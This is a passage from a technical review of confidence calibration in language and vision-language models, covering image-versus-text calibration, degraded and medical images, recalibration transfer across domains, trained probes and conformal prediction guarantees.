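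Xuan and colleagues' results on another test set, MathVista, may overstate the models' errors. They report an accuracy of 45.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.7% for the same model on the same test set. If Xuan and colleagues' scoring rejected correct answers, it also made the models look more overconfident than they were.

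### The same content as text or as an image

Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, which presents each problem in two forms. For example, a function appears both as a graph and as an equation. The table gives ECE for each form.

| Model | Mathematics: image | Mathematics: text | All subjects: image | All subjects: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.054 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
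| o1 | 0.187 | 0.007 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.353 | 0.008 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Nine of the ten models, all except o3, were better calibrated with text across all subjects. The mathematics problems were fairly easy for the models as text but much harder as images, so at least part of the calibration gap probably comes from confidence that stayed high while accuracy fell. Putting the question itself in the image also harmed accuracy and calibration, even for o3 and o4-mini.

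A vision-language model contains a language model, so it might be safe with text alone. Kim and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. They asked it questions about photos, then replaced each photo with a written description, and finally replaced each description with an image generated from it.

| Input with the question | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied average confidence (%) |
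|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 88.3 | 0.088 | 97 |
| Written description | 72.3 | 0.254 | 98 |
| Image generated from the description | 84.4 | 0.149 | 99 |

The image was generated without access to the original photo, yet it restored most of the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that the model needs a visual input for its confidence to be reliable, and that lost information can't fully explain the problem. The implied confidence in the last column suggests a simpler explanation for the calibration results. The model was almost certain of its answers in all three conditions, so ECE increased when accuracy dropped and decreased when accuracy recovered.

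On academic questions written without images, LLaVA was less accurate than Vicuna, the language model it was built on (39.8% against 53.9%). Its ECE was about twice as high (0.420 against 0.201). Here the implied confidence did differ, at 82% for LLaVA and 74% for Vicuna. Training on images seems to have made the model less accurate and more confident on plain text.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small module to generate the image-like input that LLaVA expects from the question text alone. ECE fell to 0.037 and accuracy rose to 62.2%, well above Vicuna's. The 2,000 training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the module may have learned to answer that kind of question in addition to filling in for a missing image. It also reduced overconfidence on eight question sets outside its training data, which is better evidence that the benefit is general.

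### Degraded images

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that distorting photographs makes image classifiers less accurate and worse calibrated. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a 2025 study found the same for GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. As noise, blur or compression increased, ECE rose and the models remained overconfident. Models that more often declined to answer were better calibrated.

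Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models to lower their confidence when an image gets worse. During training, they showed a model a clean image and a corrupted version with the same question. If $c_0$ is its confidence with the clean image, $c_s$ its confidence with the corrupted one and $s$ the severity of the corruption, the penalty is

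$$\max(0,\; c_s - c_0 + m + \alpha s),$$

where $m$ and $\alpha$ set how large a drop the training demands. Suppose the required drop is 0.15. A model that goes from 0.90 to 0.85 incurs a penalty of 0.10, and one that goes from 0.90 to 0.75 incurs none. A further penalty applies when a wrong answer gets nearly as much confidence as a right answer to the same question, or more.

The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Each cell gives the average over six benchmarks, first for clean images and then for severely corrupted ones.

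| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Ordinary | 43.7 → 43.6 | 0.354 → 0.364 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | With both penalties | 55.2 → 53.3 | 0.303 → 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ordinary | 52.7 → 50.0 | 0.319 → 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With both penalties | 59.0 → 56.8 | 0.287 → 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 63.0 → 61.8 | 0.323 → 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With both penalties | 64.3 → 62.4 | 0.270 → 0.294 |

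The new training lowered ECE for every model, but apparently without making confidence respond to image quality. Assuming the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence changed by less than one percentage point between clean and severely corrupted images, with or without the penalties. For two of the three models, ECE rose slightly more with corruption after the new training than after ordinary training.

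This is also a weak test, because severe corruption lowered the models' accuracy by less than three points. Either the corruption left the important details visible or the models could answer many of the questions without them. A calibrated model should also have lowered its confidence by only a few points, but the penalty requires a drop even when the model can still make out what is in the image.

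Du and colleagues made a harder test by adding noise to the parts of the image that contain the answer. As the noise increased, accuracy fell sharply while average confidence barely changed. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to respond more strongly to damaged images. Its confidence became more sensitive to noise and hidden regions on MathVision, but its ECE only fell from 0.65–0.66 to 0.62–0.65.

A model whose verbalized confidence ranks its answers poorly may still have usable information about its errors in other signals, such as token probability. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a study of two small models, token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones on degraded images with an AUROC of 0.99 in the best case, while verbalized confidence from the same model was at chance. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026)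 also found that the two signals frequently diverge in a wider range of models.

### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

Suppose a model has to subtract the value of one bar in a chart from that of another. It can misread a bar of 38 as 33, or it can read both bars correctly and get the subtraction wrong. The user can't tell from a single confidence score whether to check the chart or the arithmetic.

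Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a visual confidence $v$ and a reasoning confidence $r$, and combined them as

$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v + r}.$$

With $v = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, the combined confidence $\Phi$ is 0.45, closer to the lower of the two. $\Phi$ is not the probability that both steps are right. If each step has an independent 0.8 chance of being right, both are right 64% of the time, but $\Phi$ is 0.8. Training can compensate for this difference because it rewards the model when $\Phi$ matches the correctness of the answer.

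Xiao and colleagues had no labels for whether the model had read each image correctly, so they used a measure of visual certainty instead. They counted certainty as high if hiding most of the image changed the model's word predictions a lot and if those predictions were sharp when the image was visible. A Gemini model judged whether the image descriptions were correct, and the measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Splitting confidence into separate scores without this measure barely reduced calibration error (ECE 0.164, against 0.167 for a method with one score).

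The full method lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B over 13 benchmarks from 0.421 to 0.098, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 0.401 to 0.071. The gains were uneven on benchmarks outside the training data. The 4-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.026 on ViRL-39K, the source of its training questions, but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy was 36 points lower on MMMU-Pro, while its average confidence seems to have been only about 5 points lower. Xiao and colleagues also present an ECE of 0.017 on A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions, as a large improvement on the best competing method's 0.112, but the untrained model already had an ECE of 0.022.

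The clearest gain came when they removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Confidence with image | Confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Trained with one score | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| Trained with separate scores | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The trained model can evidently detect when an image is missing, which is easier than detecting that it has misread one. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) questions whether the model's confidence reflects its own description of the image. When parts of the reasoning before the confidence score varied, the distribution of visual confidence stayed almost the same in 64–73% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model before VL-Calibration and 70–79% after. The scores may still draw on the image directly, but they seem to depend little on the written explanation that a user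 would check.

### Medical images

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four models, most with 7 billion parameters, on 1,179 closed questions about medical images. Averaged over three datasets, the models' ECE ranged from 0.256 to 0.443, and their AUROC from 0.495 to 0.564. These calibration errors are far larger than those of the best recent models on text-only medical exams, but the image models are smaller and older, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the images.

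LLaVA-Med, a medical model, had the highest ECE, and two general models did better, so the study suggests that medical fine-tuning may harm calibration. However, MedVLM-R1, another medical model, had the lowest ECE. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, so the type of training may matter more than its subject matter.

Du and colleagues reduced ECE to between 0.145 and 0.262 by challenging the model's answer and having a second language model reassess the confidence. This second model received only the text of the exchange, so it could notice a weak argument but not check the scan. AUROC rose to at most 0.593, so a doctor still could not rely on the confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

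### Different confidence for the same answer

Like altered wording, an altered image can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three sets of visual questions. They made small, deliberate changes to the images and kept only those that left the model's full answer unchanged. They checked whether seven measures of confidence, including token probability and probes, still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

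On the original images, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. On the altered images, it was 0.09 or lower in every case, so confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is a worst case, because the attacker had access to the model's internals and knew which answers were right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested two kinds of confidence again without giving the attacker the right answers, and AUROC still fell below chance for both.

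The main results show that an attack can distort a model's confidence without changing its answer. Under attack, a system that accepted only high-confidence answers could be less accurate than one that accepted every answer. The main results don't cover verbalized confidence, sampling agreement, or how confidence behaves on ordinary blurred photos.

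## Does recalibration fitted on one domain work on another?

In several of the failures so far, the main problem was that the model's confidence was too high overall. It still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. This kind of error looks easy to fix with recalibration, which leaves the model unchanged and uses questions with known answers to learn how to adjust its confidence, for example by lowering a stated 95% to 80%.

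Simple corrections work very well on questions like the ones used to fit them. In another domain, they can improve calibration, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending largely on how accurate the model is there.

### Three ways to correct a confidence

Let $p$ be the raw confidence and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$f(p) = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

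A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls confidence towards 50% when there are two outcomes. When a model chooses among many tokens, $T$ divides every token's score, and confidence can fall below 50%.

Platt scaling uses two constants, a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$f(p) = \sigma(az + b).$$

The slope $a$ compresses or stretches the confidences, and the intercept $b$ moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. Researchers usually choose the constants that minimize the log loss on labelled answers.

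Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw confidence should never get a lower corrected one. With $c_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds

$$\min_{f \text{ non-decreasing}} \sum_i \bigl(f(p_i) - c_i\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers with raw confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 50%, 40%, 70% and 80% of them, respectively, are correct. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both their average accuracy of 0.45. The corrected confidences are 0.45, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.80.

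Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, and neither does Platt scaling if its slope is positive, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. These methods therefore correct the level of confidence but do little for a model whose confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A correction on harder and easier questions

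Suppose a model gives every answer 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time on the source questions. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.80 are 1.39, so the temperature that calibrates it on those questions is 2.94 / 1.39 ≈ 2.12. The table shows the effect of using this temperature on other questions.

| Accuracy on the new questions | Error without correction | Error with correction |
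|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 points too high | 20 points too high |
| 80% | 15 points too high | 0 |
| 87.5% | 7.5 points too high | 7.5 points too low |
| 95% | 0 | 15 points too low |

After the correction, the calibration error equals the difference in accuracy between the source questions and the new ones. The correction helps if accuracy on the new questions is below 87.5%, halfway between the original and corrected confidence. A correction fitted on an easy test will therefore usually help on a harder test but leave some overconfidence, while one fitted on a hard test can worsen calibration on an easier test.

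### From easy mathematics to hard, and back

Ma, Schell and colleagues (*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 2026) tested whether recalibration transfers between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table gives ECE for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Its last column gives ECE after isotonic regression fitted on the same dataset as the test.

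| Model | Fitted on → used on | No correction | Temperature | Isotonic | Isotonic, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama | GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen | GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Fitting on the easier set always reduced calibration error on the harder one, but most of the error remained. Fitting on the harder set made calibration on the easier one worse in three of four cases. As the worked example predicts, ECE after a transfer was roughly equal to the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Llama solved 82.4% of GSM8K and 35.0% of GSMHard, a difference of 47 points, and its ECE after a transfer was between 0.36 and 0.54. For Qwen, the difference in accuracy was 24 points, and three of its four ECEs were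 between 0.24 and 0.30.

In the one exception, a temperature fitted on GSMHard slightly improved Qwen's calibration on GSM8K. That temperature lowered confidence too little for the hard problems in GSMHard, where ECE was still 0.131, but the reduction happened to suit the easier problems in GSM8K.

Corrections fitted on one model and applied to the other had mixed results. On GSMHard they lowered ECE in all four cases, though in one by only 0.003, and Qwen's isotonic correction cut Llama's ECE from 0.622 to about 0.095. On GSM8K, Llama's corrections barely changed Qwen's ECE, but Qwen's corrections made Llama's ECE much worse. The fitted temperatures for Llama were 1.82 and 2.37 on the two sets, compared with 3.90 and 4.48 for Qwen. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature to Llama, Llama's ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.166 to 0.824. Since Llama solved 82.4% of these problems, its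 corrected confidence must have been close to zero. A high temperature can lower confidence this far because it spreads probability over the whole vocabulary.

The same effect probably explains why the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSMHard cut Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.304. The correction seems to have lowered Llama's confidence to about 5%, although it solved 35% of the problems. Llama went from extremely overconfident to extremely underconfident, and its ECE fell only because most of its answers were wrong.

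One confidence measure in the study, Monte Carlo dropout, seemed to need no correction for the harder set. It switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the token probabilities vary. Llama's ECE with this method was 0.149 on GSM8K and 0.152 on GSMHard. However, the researchers chose the dropout rate separately for each model and dataset, so the method may already include a correction for each combination.

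### Twelve transfers between question sets

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) ran a larger test with more varied questions. They used four question sets, on which Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 83% (MMLU), 75% (MMLU-Pro), 62% (TriviaQA) and 21% (PopQA). They took P(True) as the raw confidence and corrected it with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of correct answers among source questions with similar scores. The table gives Brier scores.

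| Correction fitted on | Used on MMLU | Used on MMLU-Pro | Used on TriviaQA | Used on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

Seven of the twelve transfers improved on the raw scores, and all five failures involved PopQA. Accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro differed by only 8 points, and a correction fitted on either one worked almost as well on the other as a correction fitted there.

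The three failures of corrections fitted on PopQA are consistent with the worked example, since a correction suited to 21% accuracy is far too severe for easier questions. The example does not account for the failures of corrections fitted on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and applied to PopQA, where the new questions were harder and a correction for overconfidence should have helped.

A possible reason the correction fitted on MMLU did not help on PopQA is that the raw MMLU confidence scores contained almost no information about which answers were right. A model that gave every MMLU answer 83% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.139, and the fitted correction achieved 0.137. The correction must therefore have moved most confidence scores close to 83%, which on PopQA would have raised scores that were correctly low. Confidence scores on TriviaQA were more informative (a Brier score of 0.209 after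 correction, compared with 0.236 for a constant confidence), and the correction fitted there did help on PopQA.

Fedorova and colleagues then gave the calibrator more information than a single score. Their method, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many overlapping groups of answers. It repeatedly finds the group and confidence level with the largest error and replaces those scores with the observed accuracy. Some groups were based on the question's topic, and others on ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or seriously considers two different answers. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, answered these ten questions using only the written reasoning.

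On MMLU, answers about computer security with a corrected confidence of 70–80% had an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Overconfidence in the first group offset underconfidence in the second only because of the proportions in which the two groups occurred, as in the pharmacy example. If 80% of the answers in a new domain belonged to the first group, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, only 58% would be right.

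Reasoning groups transferred better than topic groups. They improved on the raw scores in 11 of the 12 transfers, while topic groups did so in nine. From MMLU to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.245 with reasoning groups and 0.468 with topic groups. When the researchers fitted and tested on the same question set, using both kinds of group gave the best score on all four sets, but reasoning groups alone did better than the combination in 11 of the 12 transfers. A topic learned from one question set may match nothing in another, whereas an expression of doubt probably means much the same in both.

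Recalibrating with reasoning groups did not fix the overall level of confidence on the new domain. When fitted on MMLU and tested on PopQA, this method scored 0.245, much worse than the 0.166 from always giving a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on PopQA. The study covers only one model, and the usefulness of the groups depends on whether the model's written reasoning reflects its doubts.

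### Trained predictors of correctness

A probe learns from the model's activations instead of a confidence score, so it might pick up signs of error common to many subjects. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested this with five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Ordinary probes learned to use the activations before an answer to predict whether it would be right. Distilled probes learned to imitate a probe with access to the activations after the answer. The table gives the average ECE with 500 training examples.

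| Test questions | Ordinary probe | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| Another domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

Kale concludes that distilled probes transfer within a domain but not between domains. Distillation did lower ECE on a new dataset in the same domain for all five models. But changing the dataset raised the distilled probe's ECE by 0.087, about twice as much as distillation had lowered it on the original dataset.

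More training data helped only within a domain. As the number of examples rose from 25 to 500, the ordinary probe's ECE on another dataset in the same domain fell from 0.407 to 0.306. In a different domain, its ECE was 0.567 with 25 examples and 0.601 with 500. The distilled probe's ECE in that different domain ranged from 0.561 to 0.632, with no clear trend.

Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have produced a lower ECE than any figure in the table. Kale balanced the datasets so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of the questions, which means this constant confidence would have an ECE of at most 0.15. If the balance also held in the transfer tests, accuracy can't have differed by more than 30 points between domains, so differences in difficulty alone can't explain an ECE of 0.6. The probes must have given many answers a confidence near 0 or 1 that had little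 to do with whether the answers were right. Overfitting to their few hundred training examples could cause this.

Other researchers train the model itself to state better confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The model attempts each question several times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $c$ is 1 when a particular answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the rewards for the two confidences are

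$$1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2.$$

Suppose the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The best confidence before reasoning is 0.75 on every attempt, because the model has no information yet about how that attempt will go. The confidence after answering should be as close as possible to 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the two failures. A separate reward for right answers keeps the model from getting a good score by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

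Finlay and colleagues' method lowered the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% on BigMathDigits, a dataset of mathematics problems, compared with the best method that trains only one confidence. They also report the best ECE and Brier score on two datasets outside the training distribution, GPQA (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA, and competitive results on SimpleQA. They found that matching each confidence to its own target mattered most on these unfamiliar datasets.

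This result is more encouraging than the one for probes, since science and trivia differ a lot from mathematics. But the comparison is with other trained methods, and the best of them can still be badly calibrated on the new questions. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement on mathematics carried over.

### Does ranking survive better than level?

These results suggest that when the questions change, confidence may still rank right answers above wrong ones, even though it has become too high or too low overall. The clearest support comes from medicine. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained a model to judge, before answering, whether it had enough information about a patient to get the diagnosis right. They showed it the same case with different parts of the record, such as the history alone or the history with a scan, and trained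 it to predict the share of ten sampled answers that were correct.

Qwen3.5 9B was trained on one set of clinical cases and tested on another. One set, MIMIC, contains real emergency admissions, and the model has to choose among four diseases. The other, MedQA, contains exam cases, and the model has to name the diagnosis itself. The average success rate was 81% on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA.

| Test set | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other set | Trained on the same set |
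|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Brier score | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| MedQA | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC | Brier score | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| MIMIC | AUROC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

Training on either MIMIC or MedQA improved ranking on the other. Confidence levels stayed close to the success rate of the training set, so the model trained on MIMIC was overconfident on MedQA, and the model trained on MedQA was underconfident on MIMIC, where its Brier score was worse than without training. Li and colleagues conclude that ranking transfers but calibration does not. However, the transferred models gained only 44–48% of the AUROC improvement that came from training and testing on the same dataset, and each test used only about 60 patients or cases.

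In the mathematics study, Ma and colleagues also fitted Platt scaling to P(True). The constants they list provide further evidence, which they do not discuss. If only the share of right answers changes between two tests (a label shift), Bayes' theorem implies that the slope $a$ stays the same and the intercept $b$ falls by exactly as much as the log-odds of the model's accuracy. The table compares the constants for GSM8K and GSMHard.

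| Model | Slope, GSM8K → GSMHard | Fall in intercept | Fall in log-odds of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 → 0.57 | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 → 0.79 | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.18 → 0.11 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.054 → 0.065 | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 → 0.52 | 2.92 | 1.68 |

For three of the five models, the intercept fell by almost exactly the predicted amount. The slopes changed fairly little for most of the models. On these problems, P(True) seems to have kept much the same relation to correctness, and the harder test mainly required a lower intercept. DeepSeek-R1's slopes were near zero, so its P(True) was almost useless for predicting correctness even though the relation was stable.

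Other results clearly count against the hypothesis. Ranking was poor when Kadavath and colleagues applied their trivia-trained predictor to missing words, when Kyriakou and colleagues applied a French-trained probe to Japanese factual questions, and when two frontier models judged local Marathi questions before answering. One model's P(True) scores ranked answers usefully on TriviaQA but were nearly uninformative on MMLU.

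The mathematics study also found an extreme case with Qwen3 4B on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. The fitted slope was −0.30, so a higher P(True) went with a lower chance of being right. The model solved 94% of these problems, so the slope depends on very few wrong answers and may be due to chance. But using that correction on another test would have reversed the model's ranking of its answers.

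Confidence scores thus seem to keep ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the questions become harder or easier but the model's mistakes still show the same signs. The ranking often fails when those signs change, as they may between trivia and word prediction. The cross-domain experiment with probes would have been a good test of this, but Kale reports only ECE for it, which doesn't measure ranking.

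### Repairs that use labels from the new domain

The most dependable fix is to label some answers in the new domain. If the slope carries over, we need to estimate only the level, which takes few labels. With $n$ labelled answers and true accuracy $A$, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At 60% accuracy and 50 labels, this is about 7 points, much less than the 20-point error left in the worked example by the temperature fitted on another domain.

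Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples were often enough for isotonic regression to reduce ECE substantially. They needed fewer examples on GSMHard than on the easier sets, because correcting overconfidence requires examples of wrong answers. Of 50 randomly sampled Llama answers, about 32 would be wrong on GSMHard but only nine on GSM8K.

They suggest selecting more wrong answers for labelling when the model is usually right. This changes the share of right answers in the sample, so the calibrator has to undo the change. If half of the selected answers are right but 80% are right in ordinary use, the calibrator should multiply the odds of each corrected confidence by four. A confidence of 50% would then become 80%.

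Labels should also come from the model that people will use. Using the same prompt for each model, Li and colleagues found Qwen3.5 9B overconfident on all three of their datasets, but Qwen3.8 27B and Kimi K2.6 underconfident on all three. A correction fitted on Qwen3.5 9B would have made the other two models' calibration worse.

The calibrator can be a different model from the one it calibrates. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B on Kimi's success rates, and it predicted Kimi's success with a Brier score at least as good as that of Kimi trained on the same task. A 4-billion-parameter model did much worse.

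### Repairs that use unlabelled questions

Sometimes a company has plenty of questions from the new domain but no right answers. It can then reweight the labelled source questions so that they resemble the new ones. The calibrator minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(p_i), c_i\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for one answer and $w(x)$ is the ratio of target to source probability from the work of Gong and colleagues. In the pharmacy example, the share of dosing questions rises from 20% to 80%, so each dosing question gets a weight of 4 and each trivia question a weight of 0.25. The weighted accuracy on the old test is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.50, which is the model's true accuracy at the pharmacy. The calibrator can therefore learn the right level without a single labelled question from the pharmacy.

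In practice the weights are unknown, but we can estimate them by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a question a probability $d$ of coming from the target, the question's weight is $d/(1-d)$. For a dosing question, $d$ is 0.8, so the weight is again 4.

Large weights make the result less precise because a few labelled questions then have a large influence on it. The effective number of labels is about $n/(1 + \mathrm{Var}(w))$. In the pharmacy example the variance is 2.25, so 1,000 labelled questions give about the same precision as 308 equally weighted ones.

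Reweighting fails when the source has nothing similar to the new questions. For example, if the source is mathematics and the new questions are trivia, a classifier that can tell them apart almost perfectly gives nearly every mathematics problem a weight close to zero, and the weighted problems still don't resemble trivia. Reweighting also assumes that the chance of a right answer to a given question hasn't changed, so it can't correct for a concept shift, such as a new law that changes the right answer.

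Another method uses the unlabelled confidences themselves. If a label shift is the only change, right and wrong answers keep their old average confidences, $m_1$ and $m_0$. The average confidence $\bar{p}$ on the new questions then reveals the new accuracy:

$$A = \frac{\bar{p} - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

Suppose a model's confidence on the old test averaged 0.9 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. If its confidence on the new questions averages 0.72, its estimated accuracy is (0.72 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 40%. This method works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the study of medical exams by Omar and colleagues, the two averages differed by only 1.7 percentage points, so an error of one point in the new average would change the estimated accuracy by 59 points.

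### Using many domains, or reading the task

A company that doesn't know which domains people will use its model in can fit a correction on several at once. This increases the overlap between the fitting data and the new questions, but a single correction averages across the domains. If the model is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time in one domain and 60% in another, a correction fitted on equal numbers of questions from each assigns every answer 77.5% confidence, which is 17.5 points too low in the first domain and 17.5 points too high in the second.

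To do better, the calibrator has to tell the domains apart. It can use a temperature $T(x)$ that depends on the question:

$$f(p, x) = \sigma\bigl(z/T(x)\bigr).$$

For a raw confidence of 95%, the right temperature is 1 in the domain with 95% accuracy and about 7.3 in the one with 60%. The calibrator therefore has to account for how difficult a question is for the model. The reasoning groups of Fedorova and colleagues do this in a simple way, because they are based on doubt in the model's reasoning and don't depend on the subject. Training on more tasks can also help, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic to their predictor's training data.

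Such a calibrator can still fail on questions that look familiar. If a model reasons without any sign of doubt about a drug whose recommended dose has changed, the question and the reasoning give the calibrator no basis for lowering the confidence. Someone has to check such answers against the new dose.

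## Do statistical coverage guarantees survive a shift?

Unlike recalibration, conformal prediction returns a set of answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The share of cases in which the set contains the right answer is called its coverage. The method guarantees the chosen coverage for a model of any quality, even a badly calibrated one, but only if the new questions are like those used to set up the method.

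### From 99 examples to a guarantee

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled examples that were not used to train the model. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target is 90% coverage.

1. Give each example a score that is high when the model considered the right answer unlikely. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
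3. For a new question, score every possible answer and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every answer that the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. In general, with $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. If we rank the score of its right answer together with the other 99, it is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the right answer. Therefore

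$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in \text{set}(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This probability is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are trivia and 20% are about drug doses, and the sets contain the right answer to every trivia question but to only half of the dosing questions. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, as guaranteed, but coverage is 50% for a pharmacist who asks only about doses.

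Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) explain in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that an exact guarantee for every individual question would require either strong assumptions about the data or prediction sets too large to be useful. They studied a related method that deletes doubtful claims from a longer answer until, with a chosen probability, no false claims remain. Even after filtering, answers were substantially less likely to be correct on subjects that were probably rare in the training data. The filter can also delete most of an answer. For a question about the shingles vaccine, filtering with a 90% guarantee removed nearly everything GPT-3.5 had written, while filtering with a 63% guarantee and a better way of scoring claims kept almost all of it.

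### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Now suppose a pharmacy adopts this model, and 70% of its questions are about doses. The right answers to half of those questions score beyond the threshold. That is 35% of all questions, so coverage falls to 65%. The method can't detect the drop because it doesn't have the right answers to the new questions.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted how each US county's Democratic vote changed between the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, using only counties in the Eastern time zone to fit the method. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the counties elsewhere, against a target of 90%.

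They also prove a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost. Let $Z$ be the list of calibration cases followed by the new case, $Z^i$ the same list after the new case swaps places with calibration case $i$, and $R$ the function that turns a list of cases into a list of scores. Then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R(Z), R(Z^i)\bigr).$$

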